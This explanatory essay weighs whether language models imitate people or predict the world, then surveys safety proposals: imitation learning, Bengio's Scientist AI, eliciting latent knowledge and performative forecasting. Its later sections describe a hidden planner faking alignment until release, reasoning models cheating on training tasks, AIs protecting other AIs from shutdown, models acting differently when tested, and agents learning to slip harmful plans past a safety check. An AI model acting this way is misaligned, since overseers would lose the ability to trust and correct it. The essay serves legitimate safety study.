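Text contains more than the first step of the argument implies. A computer log, for instance, lists each command a programmer typed, followed by the machine's output. A model that predicts the whole log has to learn the programmer's habits and also how the machine responds, which is what a world model predicts.

Predicting ordinary writing can also require knowledge of the world, though the examples are less clear-cut. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the example of doctors writing diligently about their patients. A doctor can read a thermometer and write that a fever fell on the third day, but a model predicting that sentence from the earlier notes needs to know something about fevers. AI systems have also successfully forecast real events, which counts against Sutton's claim that language models can predict only what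 people say, although those systems often have help from search tools and market prices.

But a model can predict a record without being able to predict the effect of an action, as in the example of the election and the economy. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, a model could predict the hospital's records perfectly and still be wrong about whether the drug helps. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law also shows that a model can predict well while representing the rules poorly.

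In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel calls the debate over the term "world model" mostly semantic. He would rather ask whether a model of what people say helps a system learn about the world. That question is more useful, but Sutton's distinction still holds, because a model trained on text has not practised predicting the results of its own actions.

### Actions, responses and surprise

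During the interview, Patel objected that next-token prediction already involves predicting what comes next and correcting the model when it is wrong. This is true of pretraining. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, which is true once the model is generating text.

In the first phase of training, the text is fixed. The training program reveals each token in turn and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the log loss. At this stage, the model observes tokens. Sutton says as much elsewhere in the interview, when he argues that predicting tokens isn't a goal because the predictor doesn't influence them. His point about goals is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the same tokens actions.

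When people use the model, it draws tokens from its own probabilities, and these tokens are actions. The user's reply is the world's response to them. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what the user is likely to say. Sutton accepted that it would answer well, but said the answer was not a prediction "in the substantive sense", since the model would not change if the user said something else.

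Within a conversation, however, models do change their predictions. If a user reports that it stayed dry on five days when the model had predicted rain, the model can take this into account on the sixth, because each new probability depends on everything written so far. The weights normally stay the same, so the five dry days don't affect predictions for the next user. Sutton's third step is therefore wrong about training and about a single conversation, but right that use doesn't normally change a model lastingly.

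In a later essay, Patel tries to reconcile imitation with reinforcement learning by describing it as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. The model guesses, and its reward depends on how much probability it gave to the true token. The comparison leaves out the effect of actions on what the learner observes next, which matters most to Sutton. A robot sees different things depending on which way it turns, but the words that follow in a training text stay the same whatever the model guesses.

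### Where ground truth comes from

Sutton instead proposes that machines learn from the consequences of their actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people produces competent systems across a huge range of subjects, but argue that it can't produce new theorems or technologies beyond what people understand. They also argue that human text good enough to improve a strong system is running out.

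Silver and Sutton also object to training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which is common after the first phase of training. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can only reward ideas that the expert already appreciates. Silver and Sutton would rather train on the verdict of somebody who has eaten the cake. That verdict also comes from a person, but it measures a consequence of the recipe. They call this a grounded reward, and their other examples include exam results, heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

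The strongest argument against pure imitation in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is historical. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on the physics of 300 years ago would have reasoned as Newton did. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, which a system that only matched the experts of its day would have had no reason to do.

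Patel replies that language models no longer learn only by imitation. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and programming, so these models do have ground truth. He adds that this training would not have worked from scratch, because a system has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes.

A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. A system that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward. If it has learned from human solutions to choose correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 1.2% of attempts (0.8²⁰), which is enough to start learning. In Go, one side wins every game, so even a system that plays itself at random receives rewards. That may be why AlphaGo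 Zero could learn without human games.

AlphaProof, the mathematics program that Silver and Sutton present as an early success of learning from experience, also fits Patel's account. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks whether proofs are correct.

Sutton's answer draws on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He grants that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful. In practice, he says, researchers become attached to it, and people with more scalable methods overtake them. This prediction about researchers may prove right, but it doesn't show that a model trained on text lacks anything it needs to learn from experience.

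Patel also concedes that people still design the tasks on which models practise, and that a model learns very little from each attempt, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in a single verdict of right or wrong. Animals learn from everything they see along the way. In Sutton's design for an agent, the world model learns from all of the agent's experience, of which reward is only a small part.

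### Predicting a text and writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky agrees that language models learn to predict what people write. But he denies that this limits them to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than producing it.

Yudkowsky's example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. A person can write such a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model that has read only "8,633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. Factoring 8,633 is manageable, but there is no known practical way to factor such products on ordinary computers when they are hundreds of digits long. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to do this, but he argues that their training would reward them if they did, even though no author of such a list could do it.

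The difficulty comes from the order of the numbers. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them. A commenter, Tom Shlomi, noted that people often write about results before causes, and that a record of a chess game may name the winner at the top. One could then ask a good enough predictor to continue a record that names White as the winner. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that this would produce very strong play, because the model would still be working from human games and a chess engine would easily beat it. *Transcendence* suggests that this doubt is reasonable, since its networks outplayed weak players by imitating them but didn't surpass stronger ones.

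Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the tasks can't be ranked this way. Brains partly work to minimise errors in predicting sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. A friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a human brain to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. Doing either task perfectly would mean understanding almost everything. People and language models differ in the data they predict, their design and the limits on their resources, so Kulveit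 expects models to think like people in some respects and unlike them in others. For example, the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes may be to reproduce the process that causes them.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, added that the difficulty of a task isn't much evidence of the ability of a system that does it imperfectly. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player who ignores the code and wins a third of the time has shown no impressive ability.

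In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky confirmed that people also face many tasks they can't do perfectly, and that he was only rejecting the idea that a model trained on human text has no reason to improve once it reaches human ability. His critics accept that point. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a post from 2022, shows that models of that time beat people at the training task even though they were much worse than people at many other things. So the task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, but surpassing people at it doesn't make a system superhuman in any way that most users would care about.

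Christiano also asked whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what people will write, or thinks well by predicting what people would write and following their steps. Knowing the training objective isn't enough to settle this. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story turns out with the forecast it reaches by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. In 2023 he expected each method to be better in some ways. Later training complicates the test, because developers now reward reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not a person would reason that way.

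### Simulators and levels of description

In 2022, a writer known as janus proposed a third view, that a language model is a simulator rather than an imitator or just a predictor. A model of physics takes the present state of a system, computes the next state, and repeats. A language model can do the same with text by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. On this view, the network is distinct from the characters that appear in its output, just as the laws of physics are distinct from the objects they govern.

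Testing a language model against people or the world can give unstable results, partly because the same network can continue a conversation as a careful chemist or as someone who believes the Earth is flat. GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test, for example, doubled when it was given a persona. A test of one character measures what that character would say, and the network may contain better information than the character uses.

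Yudkowsky rejects the term "simulator" as well as "imitator". He argues that people don't predict how a piece of flint will break by using a general ability to behave like flint. Christiano agrees that models probably don't first work out whom to simulate and then simulate that person. These objections apply to a theory of what happens inside the network, so janus's description of what happens when the model generates text can still be right even if they are correct. That description fits models that have had only the first phase of training better than the assistants most people use, because developers train an assistant to keep to one character.

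Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that much of the dispute confuses levels of description. He compares them like this:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies, through their design choices |
| How it learns | Largely by predicting what the senses will report | Largely by predicting the next token |
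| What it has learned | Models of the world and ways of reasoning | Models of the world and ways of reasoning |
| How this works physically | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of activity in an artificial network |

Alexander says that a model trained to predict tokens doesn't necessarily solve problems by considering which tokens tend to follow which, just as people, whose brains evolved for reproduction, don't do arithmetic by thinking about reproduction. He cites research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model keeps track of its position in the line with a curve that winds through six dimensions, and in effect rotates this curve to compare its position with the length of the line. Its method of predicting the next token therefore involves measuring and comparing lengths.

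This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system trained to predict words can't do anything else, but it is less effective against Sutton. The idea that brains learn mainly by prediction is an influential theory, not an established fact. Even if it is correct, children also learn to predict the effects of their own actions, such as a cup falling when they push it off a table, while text mostly contains the effects of other people's actions. Alexander allows that differences between prediction tasks may matter, and this is the one Sutton has in mind.

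### Whether sampling errors build up

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different reason for thinking that language models can't get far by predicting text. They are autoregressive, which means they produce one token at a time and treat their own earlier tokens as given. He argues that each imperfect token takes the text further from anything a person would have written, and so from anything the model saw in training. A driving system trained to copy human drivers has the same problem when it drifts towards the edge of the road. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making this case in September 2025.

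Nothing would build up if the model's probabilities were exactly right. Multiplying the correct probability of each token gives the correct probability of the whole text, so the model's output would follow the same distribution as human writing at any length. For an imperfect model, let ε be its average extra log loss per token on human text, compared with a perfect predictor. Over T tokens the extra loss is Tε. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the best possible judge can then tell the model's texts from human ones with an imitation detectability (the score D from the Kreiman laboratory's study) of at most

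D ≤ ½ + ½√(Tε/2).

If ε is 0.0001, the limit is 0.54 for 100 tokens and 0.85 for 10,000, so even a very good model may become easier to distinguish from people as its output gets longer. But LeCun's conclusion depends on the text being wrong, and a text can be unlike human writing without being wrong.

To reach that conclusion, one has to assume something about mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the usual formula:

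P(no mistakes in T tokens) = (1 − e)ᵀ,

where e is the chance of a mistake at each token. The probability halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is every 70 tokens if e is 1% and every 700 if it is 0.1%. As Miranda notes, the formula assumes that e never changes, that mistakes are independent of one another, and that the model can't recover from them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds the last assumption into its measure of how far a text is from the correct one, under which later tokens can never undo an earlier error.

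Relaxing these assumptions changes the result a great deal. The table compares three cases. In the first, every token carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake. In the second, only 9% of tokens carry that risk. In the third, every token carries the 1% risk, but a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each later token. For this case, the table gives the chance that the model is on track at the end.

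| Tokens | Every mistake is fatal | Only 9% of tokens matter | Recovery is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 64% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 40% | 91% |

The 9% comes from *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which cites a measurement of how many tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that serious errors happen mainly at these key tokens, and that reliability therefore falls much more slowly than the formula suggests. But as the table shows, if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

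The more important change is that models now often recover from mistakes, detecting an error in their own reasoning and starting again. A program that checks each step, such as the proof checker Lean, can also reject a bad step so that the model tries another. Miranda proposes measuring whether systems with such a checker follow the formula or a mathematical model that includes recovery, but reports no results yet.

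Experiments confirm that a model's mistakes are not independent, but this can lower accuracy on long tasks as well as raise it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a complete plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on simple, repetitive tasks and found that accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain task length and then collapsed, faster than the formula predicts.

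LeCun therefore identified a real mechanism, but it doesn't impose a general limit on autoregressive models. How far a model can go depends on how often it catches its mistakes, which developers can improve. Reinforcement learning probably helps for the same reason DAgger helped the cloned driver, because the model practises on text it has produced itself.

### What new proofs settle and what they leave open

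In 2026, AI solved a previously unsolved Millennium Problem, as Astral Codex Ten reported. This rules out the simplest form of the claim that language models imitate people, which is that a system that starts from human text can never go beyond what the people who wrote it knew. It also shows that sampling errors needn't ruin a long, exact argument. The proof alone can't show how much of the AI's ability came from predicting text and how much from later training on problems with checkable answers.

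Sutton's main claim still holds, because he had already made an exception for mathematics. In 2025 he told Patel that finding a proof is like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of actions. He said much the same in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with Javed, his former student. In Go and in formal mathematics, the programmer can specify exactly what every move does. Sutton thinks the field still lacks systems that learn for themselves what actions do and then use that knowledge to plan.

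His position in 2026 is otherwise milder. He calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and says skilled use of language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is now that a model's weights never change while people are using it. Javed says developers can do as much training beforehand as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. This is closer to Patel's view than Sutton's position in the 2025 interview was. Sutton and Javed also have a company to promote, which gives them an incentive to describe the remaining problems as curable.

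They argue that continued learning is necessary because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains other agents. Nobody can therefore teach a system in advance everything it will need. Simulated training data don't solve this, in their view, because people have to build and correct the simulation. To train a drone in simulation to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts must first work out how to simulate the echoes, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need them to do this.

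The technical obstacle is that training a network on one new example can damage what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most barely change, and regularly adding new units with random weights so the network can keep learning. Javed accepts that some products already learn from use to a limited extent. The coding company Cursor, for example, updates models with data pooled from many users. But this doesn't let one user teach a model something specific.

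In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes doubts that imitation can provide this ability. He considers a language model trained on recordings of another program that learns an Atari game from nothing over a million rounds. That program improves by changing its weights, but the language model's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only the text in its input. Byrnes thinks it could imitate a player at any fixed level of skill, and perhaps a little learning, but not the long process by which a beginner becomes an expert.

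Commenters replied that a model might work out an idea, write itself a note explaining it clearly, and build on it later without any change to its weights. Byrnes answers that notes are useful only to a reader who can understand them. He proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed, then giving it the textbooks to read. Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because each concept relies on several others that it would have to grasp again for every token it writes. His critics think that a model trained to write explanations suited to itself might succeed. Some of his evidence needs rechecking, since he wrote in March 2026 that language models had not been producing useful new concepts in mathematics.

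## Which standard makes for safer systems

Safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system more capable than people would be safer if it had learned to act as people do or to predict what is true. A system that imitates people should stay within the range of what people do, but it may also imitate their faults. A system that predicts need not have goals, but people act on its answers, and developers can build it into a system that acts.

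### Why copying people might be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a highly advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had such control. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, which a highly advanced imitator should not be.

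The argument is only about extinction. People commit fraud and start wars, and a good copy of them might do the same. It also depends on how accurate the imitation remains over a long period of use. Let K be the system's total extra log loss on the person's behaviour over that whole period, compared with a perfect predictor of the person. If the person would never cause a certain disaster, the chance that the copy causes it is at most

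1 − e^(−K).

With an extra loss of 0.0001 per token, this limit on the chance of disaster is 1% for 100 tokens, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for a million. These figures assume the worst case, in which every error contributes to the disaster. Most real errors would be harmless, but a low loss on human data can't by itself rule out a rare and terrible act over a long run.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which assume that some part of the imitator could pursue its own aims. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. A network might compute a person's plan for buying computer parts and use it to predict that person's emails. Any emails it then sends are the ones the person would have sent.

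### A hidden planner

The most serious of the six objections is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, mainly with examples from reinforcement learning. In the case of imitation, a network might come to contain a planner that has its own goal and understands that it is being trained. Training would change the planner if it imitated people badly, so it would imitate them well until training stopped, then pursue its own goal after release. During training it would behave exactly like an honest imitator, so nobody could tell the two apart from the training data.

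Cohen and Hutter first reply that the planner would have no reason to hold these beliefs. During training, its choices affect only a short computation, and it never observes them affecting anything outside it. A simpler model, in which nothing exists after the computation ends, would work equally well.

This reply is less convincing for language models than for a network that copies steering. Many texts describe how companies train and release language models, and a network that predicts those texts well has to learn about the process. Cohen and Hutter, answering a related objection, point out that knowing about computers on Earth is different from having a model of how one's own choices affect them. But a very capable system might not find it difficult to get from one to the other. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and changed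 their behaviour. Current systems usually learn by reinforcement as well as imitation, though, so these results are weak evidence about imitation alone.

The second reply is better. A deceptive network must contain, besides its planner, a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do. The planner's parameters would be more useful for something else, so training should gradually repurpose them.

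This explains why a hidden planner would bring no advantage in training, but it doesn't show that training would remove one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes parameters only to the extent that they affect the loss, and a planner that approves everything may barely affect the loss. Cohen and Hutter think the parameters would change anyway, but they acknowledge that this depends on the network's design and that their argument isn't conclusive.

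### How long the protection might last

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes agrees that imitation has kept language models fairly safe so far. He attributes about 99% of their competent behaviour to copying what people would write. As an illustration, he guesses that an untrained network might produce a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, rising to 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later training. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of that rise on a logarithmic scale. Models pick up human habits along with the competence. People who write kindly are seldom hiding a plan to betray someone, so the same is usually true of a model that copies them.

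Brains do not turn observation directly into behaviour. Someone who sees people queueing for ice cream learns where to get it, but joins the queue only if they want some. People do often copy one another, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts that make fitting in rewarding. He expects future AI to learn by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do, but without those instincts. Such a system would treat human behaviour purely as information, and would be kind only when kindness served some other goal. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce these instincts.

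Byrnes thinks the protection is already weakening in language models. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that after pretraining a model has 30 sincerely friendly patterns of behaviour for every one that seems friendly but would turn harmful if it had the chance. Training on people's ratings removes rude and incoherent patterns but leaves the ratio at 30 to 1, because raters can't tell the two kinds apart. Training on checkable results then rewards whatever works, including cheating. If each round of this training doubles the relative weight of the harmful pattern, the ratio is 30 to 32 after five rounds.

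The doubling is arbitrary, and the real effect could be much smaller. Byrnes relies partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. He acknowledges that developers can reduce the problem by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. His forecast of a new, brain-like kind of AI is more speculative.

Cohen and Hutter also think that systems trained to plan competently over long periods are dangerous, and they want regulators to treat pure imitators differently. Their defence of imitation only partly applies to today's assistants, because developers also train these with reinforcement learning.

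### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues regard imitation as part of the danger. People try to stay alive and protect their friends, and a system that learns from their writing may acquire similar drives without anyone intending it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Bengio gave the example of AI systems that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. *AI Safety* (2026) also suggests that imitation could explain this behaviour, because it doesn't help with the user's task. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

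Training on people's approval adds to the danger because it rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. This encourages flattery and, in a more capable system, could encourage manipulation.

These concerns are compatible with the case for imitation, and Cohen co-wrote both papers. An ordinary wish to survive doesn't enable a person to take over the world, but a system with the same wish might do so if it were far more capable. It would then no longer be a good imitation of anyone.

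The alternative that Bengio and colleagues propose, Scientist AI, is a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior,

P(*y* | *x*, D),

which is the probability that statement *y* is true, given the context *x* and the data D. The calculation starts from a broad prior, for example one that favours simple causal explanations, and updates it on the data. The data stay fixed during training, and nothing that happens because of the predictor's answers, including the accuracy of its later forecasts, may count for or against it.

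### One sentence through the pipeline

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society's website, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². A language model would learn to produce such sentences in similar contexts. Scientist AI would process the sentence in four steps:

1. Software records it as a claim, with its source and date. The record is true, because the society did write this. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go into the data as facts.
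2. A component called the Explainer proposes reasons why the society wrote the sentence, such as its members' shared beliefs. It must always include the possibility that the claim is true.
3. The predictor gives each possible reason a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities so that they fit the rest of the data, including physical measurements.
4. A user can now ask whether the Earth is accelerating upward and get an answer near 0, or ask whether the society says so and get an answer near 1.

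Bayes' rule governs the third step:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim made | true) / P(claim made | false).

If a society would publish a sentence with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and publication doesn't change the odds that the sentence is true, however often the society repeats it. If a laboratory would report a result with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false, its report multiplies the odds that the result is true by 90. A system that only imitates people, by contrast, becomes more likely to say a sentence the more often they repeat it.

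The software for the first step doesn't exist yet, and Bengio and colleagues specify it "solely at the level of requirements". They require it to record most sources as claims, because if it recorded a false claim as a fact, the predictor would treat the falsehood as a measurement. This is sensible, but it leaves few statements marked as facts outside science, mathematics and computing. For history or people's intentions, the predictor would have to learn what "is true" means largely from claims.

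### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They first choose a disaster to avoid. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety check, would raise the log-odds of that disaster by more than a set amount. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).) They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

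When untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is 10¹² instead, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

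Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 of its replies to each of them. If every error had an independent probability of 1%, all 10,000 would occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, a single misunderstanding about one kind of harm could cause all 10,000 errors, and the relevant probability would then be the probability of that misunderstanding. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences.

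The proof takes only a few lines because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Nobody can calculate R or C directly for a real network. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, but they could not prove it by finding none. The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the check, and it does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the predictor.

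*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The mathematics supports this only if its assumptions hold, and they have not yet been tested on a working system.

### What people would believe and what is true

A system trained only on people's answers may learn to report what a person would believe, even if its developers want it to report the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

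Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict the camera's video correctly, the AI must in some sense have information about the tampering. The developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there, so they add a part to the network, called the reporter, and train it to answer such questions in cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

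Training could produce a reporter that puts the AI's own information into words (a direct translator) or one that works out what a person watching the video would conclude (a human simulator).

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
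| A thief takes it, and the camera still shows it | No | Yes |

Only the first two kinds of case can appear in training with reliable answers, and the two reporters give the same answers in both. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases, though, the direct translator's answers differ from 1% of the labels and the human simulator's from none, so training favours the simulator, which is also the better system by the standard of human-likeness.

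Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even if people mark every answer correctly, no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to make it honest. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about weather reports that include rainfall but not sunshine, so developers can check only its answers about rain. An honest system and one that gives whatever answer an evaluator would accept can therefore receive identical rewards but give different answers about sunshine.

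Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. But the theorem rules out certainty that a system is honest without establishing how likely dishonesty is, so a method could still make honesty very probable.

Bengio and colleagues try to do this with the two ways of marking statements. They expect the predictor to learn the difference because one fact can explain many records. A stolen diamond, for instance, would explain a lighter pedestal, a guard's report and a jeweller's testimony. If the predictor took "the diamond is gone" to mean "people would say the diamond is gone", it would need another explanation for the lighter pedestal.

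This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on evidence that distinguishes the two meanings. If every record fits both, the only basis for choosing between them is the preference for simple explanations, and the human reading might sometimes be simpler. Bengio and colleagues list the success of factual explanations among the assumptions that need testing. They also accept that a network might hold information it can't express in words, so they claim only to have partly solved the problem.

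In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that safety requires only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For statements that the evidence can settle, the predictor would answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It might answer "unknown" even when it has the relevant information, but with enough data and computing power its confident answers would be reliable. A safety check could then reject any plan for which the predictor answers "unknown" when asked whether it would cause harm.

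When asked what might be difficult, Bengio said the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift. He suggested testing for this by comparing their meaning with how a normal language model understands the same words. That would catch many misreadings, but it may fail in the case that matters most, because a model trained on human text could make the same mistake as the person watching the camera.

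### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An honest predictor can still affect events because people read its forecasts and respond. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, accepts that even a system that only answers questions acts on the world indirectly.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when a forecast does not affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that such a rule can reward manipulation when the forecast does. Suppose that publishing a probability *f* of a bank run frightens customers, so that the chance of a run becomes 0.3 + 0.5*f*.

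| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 60% matches the chance it produces. But a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, score by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 80%.

Other scoring rules can help. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows how to make the problem as small as desired for yes-or-no questions, but proves that its guarantee can't be tightened in this way for questions with more than two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between predictors.

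Scientist AI removes the incentive by never training on the outcomes of its published forecasts. It treats publication as an action and looks for a forecast *q* that remains correct once people have read it:

*q* = P(event | do(publish *q*)).

For the bank, this gives 0.6. Other questions have several solutions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate, because the first would keep investors away and the second would bring in their money. Both are honest, so requiring honesty doesn't settle which one the system should publish, and its choice will shape the company's future.

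When several different forecasts would each prove accurate if made, a predictor with a hidden preference could steer events by choosing among them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves left or right along a line, where the chance of a move to the right matches whatever the predictor forecasts between 25% and 75%. The predictor could drive the counter to position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

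Their formal condition, consequence-invariance, limits this by requiring a predictor to treat futures alike if they are symmetrical under its prior. If left and right are symmetrical, any pull towards 10 must be matched by an equal pull towards −10, so the predictor can't drive the counter to 10 from every starting point. It could still drive the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. Strictly, the condition applies to the ideal posterior. A partly trained predictor may violate it, because only the training process has to be neutral.

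When several forecasts would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues have separate code choose among them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. People can at least inspect and dispute such a rule. Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the system publish a range. Under certain assumptions about how people react, the range for a yes-or-no question runs from the probability if no forecast is published to the self-fulfilling probability. If the bank had a 40% chance of a run with no forecast, and the self-fulfilling probability was 60%, the system would publish 40% to 60%.

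One drawback of giving a range is that it can be too wide to be useful. Any range that included both of the founder's answers would span at least 10% to 90%. It would accurately reflect how much depends on the forecast, but it would hardly help her decide whether to start the company.

Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer also gives a single number. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the founder and her investors will read the answer.

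### A predictor inside an agent

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor's first use would be to check the actions of existing AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates that installing it would raise the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 0.5%. The log-odds would rise by 1.6, so a check that allows a rise of at most 1 would block the patch.

Many small risks can each pass this kind of check. A hundred patches that each raise the log-odds of failure by 0.05 would all be allowed, but if their effects added up, its probability would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approving each step doesn't make the whole sequence safe, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget.

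An agent can also exploit the predictor's mistakes. If the check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, it will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes a single harmful plan, but an agent that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. An agent trained against the check could learn where it fails and get harmful plans through more often.

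Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his remedy is to train the agent and the check together in one network. Developers would keep the agent from optimising its plans where the check is uncertain, and the check would reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. This requires the check to estimate its own uncertainty at least roughly. The safety theorem doesn't cover the agent, which Bengio was still working on when he gave the interview.

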